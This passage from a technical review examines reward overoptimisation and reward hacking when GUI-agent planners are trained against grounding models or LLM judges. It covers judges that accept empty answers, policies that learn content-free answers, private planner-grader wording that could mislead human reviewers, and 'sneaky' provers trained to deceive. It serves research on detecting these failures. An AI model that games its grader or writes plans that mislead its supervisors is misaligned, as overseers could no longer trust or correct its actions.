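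Using the lowest score also rejects many good plans, though. If each of the three models independently accepts 80% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, all three accept only 51% of the good plans and 0.1% of the bad. That loss of good plans may be acceptable on ordinary web pages, but on tiny icons, using the lowest score would leave very few rewards.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. It also found that one reward model with three output heads did about as well as three separate models, with less compute.

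Another remedy is to retrain the grader on the policy's new outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k stages, with a new grader for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the example above, the policy that ended at zero would finish at 2.68 with three stages. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but each round helps less than the last.

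### Trained verifiers in mathematics

In 2025, researchers ran into overoptimisation even in mathematics, which should have been safe because a program can check a model's answer against a reference and reward it for being right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-written rules for checking answers with models that judge whether an answer matches the reference.

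The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, with precision above 99%. But they missed about 14% of correct answers on average, usually because the answer was in an unexpected form. On one difficult dataset they missed 22%. They missed more correct answers from stronger policies, because those policies solved harder problems whose answers can take many forms.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid grader, in which a model rechecks answers that the rules reject. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model doing the rechecking, a policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone.

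Training that judge for the job made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worse as a reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's grades for the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write answers that had no mathematical content but that the judge still accepted.

The table compares three judges. Precision and recall are calculated on answers that the rules had rejected. The attack column gives the share of deliberately meaningless or misleading answers that each judge accepted, for the most effective of six types. All figures are percentages.

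| Judge | Precision | Recall | Worst attack | As a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1.5B | 68 | 49 | 25.5 | No hacking seen |
| Same model after training | 73 | 62 | 35.0 | Hacking after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify, 3B | 90 | 78 | 1.1 | No hacking seen |

Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't measure how reliable a grader will be when a policy is trained against it. The untrained judge accepted a quarter of the answers in one attack, yet it caused no trouble in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to discover the judge's faults, in which case a stronger policy might discover them.

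xVerify outputs only a verdict, whereas the other two judges write out their reasoning first. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to steer the verdict. That's plausible, but xVerify also differs in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Hand-written rules are still not always the better choice. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters a great deal when answers are hard to check by rule.

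### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept approving them. Xing and colleagues' captioner had collapsed in much the same way.

The team then gave a range of judges ten answers that contained no solution, on five sets of questions. Each judge also received the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judges accepted these answers, on average and for the worst combination of answer and question set.

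| Judge | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist this | 0.1 | 2.9 |

For a policy in training, the last column matters more than the average, since it needs only one answer that works.

These false accept rates depend heavily on the setup. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B with similarly empty answers, and it accepted only 0.4% of them. The two teams used different prompts and questions, so a false accept rate seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better. These rates also make Huang and colleagues' use of GPT-4o as the standard of truth seem a little less reliable, although GPT-4o did catch the collapse.

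The most effective remedy was a simple addition to the judge's training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM, rejected nearly all the empty answers, including kinds it had not trained on. Its judgments matched people's as closely as GPT-4o's did.

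Removing the question from the prompt and showing the judge only the two answers also helped. Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate fell from 87.6% to 0 on a set of school arithmetic problems. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where the judge often needs to see the question to assess the answer. Having the judge reason first and vote five times was unreliable, and it raised the smaller Qwen model's average false-accept rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

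Weaker judges may also pass very long wrong answers, according to *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which does not report how often this happens.

### How far this applies to a grounding model

A judge answers yes or no, so one empty answer can earn a reward on every question if it reliably produces a yes. No single output from a grounding model is right on every screen, because the target box moves. A plan that always sent the click to the same point would hit only about 0.4% of targets measuring 200 by 40 pixels, if they were spread evenly over a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. The closest thing to a universal plan is a vague one, such as "the button", which works wherever the target is the most prominent element.

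The 0/1 reward also has a ceiling, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising indefinitely. Once every plan in a group hits the target, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce, which removes the pressure to raise the score further on easy screens. On hard screens, such as toolbars full of tiny icons, the grounding model rejects most good plans, and a false accept may be the only success in its group. If a planner learns bad habits from this reward, they will probably start on these screens.

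A grounding model also usually outputs only two coordinates, with no written reasoning that a plan could steer. The closest evidence that this helps is xVerify's results, but they come from judging mathematics answers. The shortness of plans offers less protection, because Co-EPG's phone prompt allows 30 words and the answers that exploited the judges were often far shorter.

There are also reasons to expect more trouble. Gao and colleagues point out that researchers have found adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that produce wildly wrong outputs, in all kinds of neural networks. Grounding models probably have them too. The planner can't alter the screenshot, but it chooses every word of the plan. Co-EPG's grounding model is also no larger than many planners, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments small graders failed sooner.

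Repeated rounds could help or hurt. Co-EPG retrains its grounding model after each round, which resembles the retraining that Gao and colleagues recommend, but they have in mind fresh feedback from people. Co-EPG adds new plans to the training data if its current grounding models can follow them, so a wrongly accepted plan can become an example for the next grounding model. The planner and grounding model might even drift towards wording that works only between the two of them.

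A grounding reward seems much safer than an LLM judge's verdict, as long as people recorded the targets. The known case of a GUI planner exploiting its reward, in which Apple's agent prolonged its runs, involved judges and badly chosen reward values, not a grounding model. Co-EPG also trained for only three passes over its data in each round, with a KL penalty, so it may have stopped well short of any peak in plan quality. That is a guess, because its scores come from the end of each training stage and don't track plan quality over a long run.

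### An experiment that would show the curve

A team could measure this by adapting the design of Gao and colleagues:

1. Train a planner with GRPO against one frozen grounding model, without a KL penalty and for perhaps ten times as long as usual. Include plenty of hard screens, or the reward will reach its ceiling too early.
2. Save the planner at regular intervals and measure its KL divergence from the starting model.
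3. At each point, have the planner write plans for screens it has not trained on. Record how often the grounding model hits the target from these plans, and how often people do when they see only the screenshot and the plan.
4. Repeat the run with grounding models of several sizes, and with a panel that uses the lowest score.

If the policy were overoptimised, the grounding model would hit the target more often using the policy's descriptions, while people would hit it less often. The action type and text need separate scores, since improvements in them could hide worse descriptions.

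Collecting enough human clicks is manageable. If people hit the target about 75% of the time, detecting a drop of three percentage points takes roughly 1,700 plans per measurement, or 17,000 clicks for ten measurements. Using the same screens every time would reduce that number.

A stronger grounding model from an unrelated family could replace most, but not all, of the people, because the two models may share a mistake. Both hit rates would then rise while the plans got worse.

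## Plans that only the grading model understands

A planner and a grounding model can develop wording that works between them but misleads people and other grounding models. Suppose the car-search page has one field for the search radius and another for the car's mileage. After several rounds of training, the planner calls the radius field "the mileage box". The grounding model was trained on this planner's plans, so it clicks the radius field. The agent types "50", the page lists cars within 50 miles, and the plan gets a reward of 1. But a person reading the plan would think the agent filtered for cars driven 50 miles, and another grounding model would click the mileage field.

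A careful person couldn't follow this plan, so rewarding it is a false accept. Unlike the usual case of overoptimisation, this one doesn't hurt the agent's work. The agent clicks the right field and finishes the task, and only the plan's wording is wrong, so a team that tracked completed tasks wouldn't notice the problem.

Wording that only the grounding model understands does no harm if the agent always runs with that model and its user checks only the results. It matters a lot if people supervise the agent by reading its plans, because someone might approve "open the order summary" when the click will land on "Pay now". Showing the reviewer the exact spot the agent is about to click would help more than better wording, but it wouldn't help anyone who later reads only the plans.

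Private wording also causes problems if developers replace the grounding model, which they will often want to do because newer ones are much more accurate. Gou and colleagues favoured split agents partly because a grounding model can work with any planner, and private wording between the two removes that advantage.

A planner trained with a frozen grounding model can exploit only the oddities that the model already has. If the grounding model also trains on the planner's output, the pair can develop new conventions. CES keeps its executor frozen, while SWIRL and Co-EPG update theirs, which leaves more room for private wording.

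### Language drift in pairs of trained agents

Researchers call the general problem language drift. Much of the early work on it used pairs of small neural networks that had learned ordinary language before training on a shared task.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game in which one agent translated French into English and another translated that English into German. During training, the first agent was rewarded when the second produced the right German, but it was not given the correct English. The German improved while the English moved further from human translations. The English sentence has the same role as a plan, because the reward depends only on its effect on the next model.

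One remedy rewarded English to which a separate language model gave a high probability. This keeps sentences fluent, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. The sentences described photographs, so the other remedy rewarded English that matched the right photograph. Using both worked best.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied a game closer to grounding in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker described an image, and a listener had to pick it out from several others. They distinguished three kinds of drift:

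- The sentences stop being grammatical.
- The words stop matching what is in the image.
- The sentences are fluent and fit the image, but the speaker and listener use them in a way that a person wouldn't.

The last kind is the hardest to detect because the sentence looks normal. Their remedy was to keep the language model fixed, have it generate several candidate descriptions, and train only the choice among them. This worked better with human listeners than the other methods they tried. It limits bad grammar and false descriptions, but the chosen description can still be suited to one particular listener. This happened with the referring expressions Luo and Shakhnarovich selected, which their comprehension model interpreted correctly far more often than people did.

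In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Yuchen Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copied a pretrained "student" to make a "teacher", trained the teacher on the game for a while, and had the student imitate the teacher's output for a limited number of steps. Then they copied the improved student and repeated the process. The idea is that brief imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than odd ones. The method needed no fluency reward or images, and it reduced drift and improved task success in both a simple naming game and the translation game.

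Each remedy has a rough counterpart in training planners, although the teams that built these systems didn't necessarily adopt it for this reason.

| Remedy for language drift | Closest counterpart for a planner |
|---|---|
| Reward for fluent language | KL penalty for moving away from the starting planner |
| Check by a separate model that sees the image | Outside grounding models in Co-EPG's panel |
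| Choice among a fixed model's sentences | Choice among several plans from an untrained planner |
| Repeated imitation of a trained teacher | Supervised fine-tuning on new plans at the start of each Co-EPG round |

Later work on large language models found a related effect without any partner. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model mainly on whether its final answers were correct, and its written reasoning began to mix languages. A reward for keeping to one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered accuracy. Large pretrained models don't always keep their writing readable when the reward doesn't depend on readability.

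Drift is probably slower in a grounding task than in the translation game. The German translator had only the English sentence, whereas a grounding model also has a screenshot full of printed labels. The planner can easily quote a label, which usually works for any reader. A private code is more likely for unlabelled icons, which have no obvious name to quote.

### Training against a weaker checker

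Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train for readability directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems. When they trained a strong model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these heavily optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

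Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on both provers' solutions, and the game repeats.

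As training went on, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although no person had taken part in the game. They became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so this kind of training also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. Training for readability also limited the helpful prover's accuracy, which rose roughly half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone.

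The verifier in the game became harder to fool because it trained on deliberate attempts to fool it. Co-EPG's grounding model trains only on plans that passed the check, so it gets no practice at rejecting bad ones. Writing for a small grounding model, which is also a weak checker, may therefore not keep plans plain.

A closer equivalent would add a sneaky planner, rewarded when it describes a different element and the grounding model still clicks the radius field. The grounding model would then learn to click the element that the words describe. A person or another model would have to label that element, so the method would save less annotation work.

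### Clearer plans, chosen by their own reader

Co-EPG's plans seem to have become easier for people to read. In the car-search example from Zhao and colleagues, the first version of the planner merged several elements into one ambiguous plan and chose the wrong value. The last version quoted the field's label. Anyone can find a printed label, so a plan that quotes one is unlikely to be a code that only the grading model understands. But the team chose this one example to illustrate progress, so it doesn't show how common such plans are.

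Co-EPG's broader evidence is a rise in purity, its term for the share of plans that grounding models can follow. But Co-EPG's own grounding models do some of the checking, so purity can rise without any plan becoming clearer. Suppose the checkers are one outside model and one of Co-EPG's own, and each can follow 70% of the plans at first. After training on the planner's habits, Co-EPG's model follows 86%, while the outside model still follows 70%. The average rises from 70% to 78%.

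The same models also determine which plans enter the next dataset. If one success is enough, a plan that only Co-EPG's grounding model can follow enters it, and the next planner and grounding model are both trained on that plan. If every model has to succeed, the outside models filter the plan out. Scoring all the datasets with one fixed model from another family would show how much of the gain is real.

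Coordinates are another possible code. When the planners write plans for the dataset, the prompt gives them the target box in pixels. A plan such as "the field at 640, 412" would pass the check easily, because the grounding model could copy the numbers, but a person would have to measure the screen to find the field. The prompt asks for a description of the element, and Zhao and colleagues report no plans of this kind. However, their reward wouldn't penalise one.

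The panel of three graders gives some protection during reinforcement learning against plans that only one grader can follow. Suppose a group of seven plans has three that all the graders can follow, two that only Co-EPG's own model can follow, and two that none can. If the graders have equal weights, the rewards are 1, 0.33 and 0. The two plans that only Co-EPG's model can follow fall below the group's mean of 0.52, so each has an advantage of −0.44. If Co-EPG's model were the only grader, they would each have an advantage of +0.63.

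Zhao and colleagues intended to give their own model extra weight. This makes sense for the agent's accuracy, but it also increases the reward for wording that only their model understands. If no plan in the group works for the outside models, a plan that works only for theirs still scores highest.

### SWIRL's executor and other writers

SWIRL's Interactor trained for 20 rounds on instructions from its partner model, the Navigator. If the pair had drifted far from ordinary language, the Interactor might have become worse at following instructions from other sources.

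The Interactor still follows people's instructions well. When Lu and colleagues gave it the human-written step instructions from AndroidControl, it got 78.8% of steps and 92.2% of clicks right. The next best model in their comparison got 68.2% of steps right, despite having 7 billion parameters to the Interactor's 3 billion. The Interactor also did well on instructions for websites and desktop software, although all its training examples came from phones.

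The grounding model could also follow GPT-5's instructions. On the high-level AndroidControl tasks, its click accuracy was 74.6% with GPT-5's instructions and 71.2% with the Navigator's. On GUI-Odyssey, it was 62.7% with GPT-5's and 66.4% with the Navigator's. If the Navigator and the grounding model relied on a private code, accuracy would be much higher with the Navigator's instructions on both benchmarks.

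This evidence tests only the Interactor, however, which could have learned the Navigator's writing habits while still understanding ordinary English. Testing whether the Navigator's instructions make sense to others would require giving them to other executors or to people. Lu and colleagues argue that explicit instructions make the agent more transparent and its actions easier to audit, but their benchmarks score only the actions.

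### Swapping the executor in CES

CES includes the missing half of that test. Deng and colleagues trained their coordinator and state tracker with GUI-R1-7B as the executor, then paired them with three other executors. They also prompted each of those executors to act as coordinator, state tracker and executor itself. The table gives the percentage of correct steps.

| Executor | AMEX: alone | AMEX: prompted in all roles | AMEX: with trained planner | GUI-Odyssey: alone | GUI-Odyssey: prompted in all roles | GUI-Odyssey: with trained planner |
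|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1-3B | 35.81 | 29.12 | 43.38 | 32.49 | 14.44 | 38.04 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.48 | 44.91 | 47.24 | 35.82 | 37.53 | 46.65 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 43.16 | 56.34 | 52.05 | 39.60 | 53.88 | 56.75 |

The trained planner and tracker improved on the executor alone in all six comparisons, by 5.6 to 17.2 points. If the coordinator had learned wording that suited only GUI-R1-7B, that executor should have gained the most. On AMEX it gained the least, 4.8 points, while the unfamiliar executors gained 6.8 to 8.9.

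Click accuracy is more informative because it depends more directly on how well an instruction identifies an element. With the trained planner, GUI-R1-7B's click accuracy was 61.6% on AMEX and 63.8% on GUI-Odyssey. The three unfamiliar executors scored 61.2% to 66.3% on AMEX and 61.4% to 65.4% on GUI-Odyssey. The smallest, UI-R1-3B, got fewer whole steps right than GUI-R1-7B, mainly because it chose the wrong type of action more often.

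These results make it unlikely that the plans rely heavily on wording only the grading model understands, but they could still do so slightly. Choosing better steps helps every executor, and that benefit could hide a small loss from odd wording. The coordinator and all four executors are also built on Qwen2.5-VL, so the test would not detect wording that only this model family can follow.

The 32-billion-parameter executor looks like an exception on AMEX but not on GUI-Odyssey. On AMEX, it scored 56.34% when prompted to fill all the roles and 52.05% with the trained planner, which could suggest that it struggled with the planner's wording. On GUI-Odyssey, it scored 53.88% when prompted to fill all the roles and 56.75% with the trained planner.

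The size of the planner is a simpler explanation. When Deng and colleagues prompted the 32-billion-parameter model in all roles, it replaced a 7-billion-parameter coordinator and a 4-billion-parameter tracker, so they were comparing a large untrained planner with a small trained one. Size does seem to matter, because the system became clearly worse when they retrained it with a 3-billion-parameter coordinator.

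The steps used for reinforcement learning came only from GUI-Odyssey, which would explain why the small planner wins there and loses on AMEX. The large executor's click accuracy on AMEX was 63.8% with its own instructions and 63.1% with the coordinator's, which is also evidence against a wording problem.

Pairing an untrained 7-billion-parameter coordinator with the same large executor would remove the difference in size. Testing a trained 32-billion-parameter coordinator would show whether training still helps a planner that is already strong.

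### Stated reasoning and action in driving models

Rewarding the result can also leave a model's stated reasons inconsistent with its behaviour. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues studied this in models that plan a car's path (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, 2026). Such a model describes the scene, writes a justification, names a manoeuvre, and then outputs the path as a list of points. The researchers call reasoning functional if it improves the action and faithful if it reflects how the model actually chose the action.

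The team used 200 driving scenes to compare an existing model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator compared the written reasoning, and the team compared the predicted paths. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Next they trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to check five links:

- whether the description fits the camera image
- whether the justification follows from the description
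- whether the named manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

The table compares copies of one driving model trained using GRPO with different rewards. The models were trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path. The last three columns give the percentages of outputs that pass all five checks, the check on the scene description, and the check of the path against the justification, respectively.

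| Training | Path error | All five links | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.117 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| Reward for the path | 4.169 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Reward from a general judge model | 4.282 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Reward for the path and from Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 |

Rewarding only the path made the reasoning more consistent, so a functional reward doesn't necessarily make words and actions less consistent with each other. But most outputs still failed at least one check, and the match between path and justification improved much more (15.9 points) than the match between description and image (3.7 points). A planner trained on its clicks may similarly produce clearer plans with little change in the three sentences of reasoning before them.

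Adding Pinocchio raised full consistency by 18 points, but path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. Some of the consistency gain may be specific to Gemini 3.1 Pro's grading, because Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also graded the final outputs. In a separate check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four people on 87 to 95% of the verdicts for each link, excluding ties. A system that learns to produce outputs Gemini grades as consistent could still exploit the cases where Gemini and people disagree.

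Foutter and colleagues also added hazards, such as falling cyclists, to 66 images. The version trained with Pinocchio both recognised the hazard and responded properly in five images (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the version trained on the path alone. The difference is only two images, though Foutter and colleagues present it as support for faithful reasoning in rare situations.

Reasoning can also be consistent with an action that was chosen for other reasons. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this and define true faithfulness by intervention. If someone changes the named manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path should turn right.

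The driving model can produce actions that don't depend on its own words. A split GUI agent has an advantage here because its grounding model never receives the planner's private reasoning or the user's request, so the plan is its only instruction for the next step. The advantage is incomplete because the grounding model also receives the screenshot. If it would click a big orange button whatever the plan describes, the plan isn't controlling the click.

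### Tests for private wording

The easiest test is to edit the plans. Changing a working plan from "the search radius field" to "the price field" should move the click to the price field. If the click stays where it was, the grounding model is choosing it from the screenshot rather than the plan. If it moves somewhere else, the agent and the grounding model may be using words in an unusual way. The test needs no human readers, only a program that has the locations of both fields.

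A grounding model from an unrelated family can test whether the plans' gains depend on the grading model. It should have played no part in training or data selection, and it should be about as accurate as the original on descriptions written by people. Both models act on plans from before and after reinforcement learning, on the same screens. If the original model's hit rate rises from 70% to 80% but the outside model's rises only from 70% to 72%, about eight of the ten points are specific to the planner's pairing with the original model. If both rise to 80%, the planner has probably learned to choose better elements or describe them more clearly.

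Paraphrasing catches a different kind of code. A language model that can't see the screen rewrites each plan with the same meaning, and the original grounding model acts on the new version. If success depended on a strange phrase or a particular word order, the hit rate should drop. Paraphrasing always loses some detail, so a drop suggests a code only if it is larger than the drop for plans from before training. The paraphrase must also keep quoted labels, since changing "MILES FROM LOCATION" to "distance from here" would make a clear plan harder to follow. This test can miss fluent plans with shifted meanings, such as "the field for the car's mileage", which might still lead the original grounding model to the radius field.

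If people will supervise the agent, people also have to test its plans. Each reader gets a screenshot and a plan, then clicks on the element the plan describes or answers "I can't tell". Wrong clicks and "I can't tell" answers need to be counted separately, because a reviewer who can't follow a plan can stop and ask, but one who confidently picks the wrong element will approve an action without knowing what it is.

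People don't need to check every plan. If the outside grounding model fails on 200 of 2,000 plans that worked for the original, they can start with those 200. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because both models can interpret a plan in the same way even when no person would.
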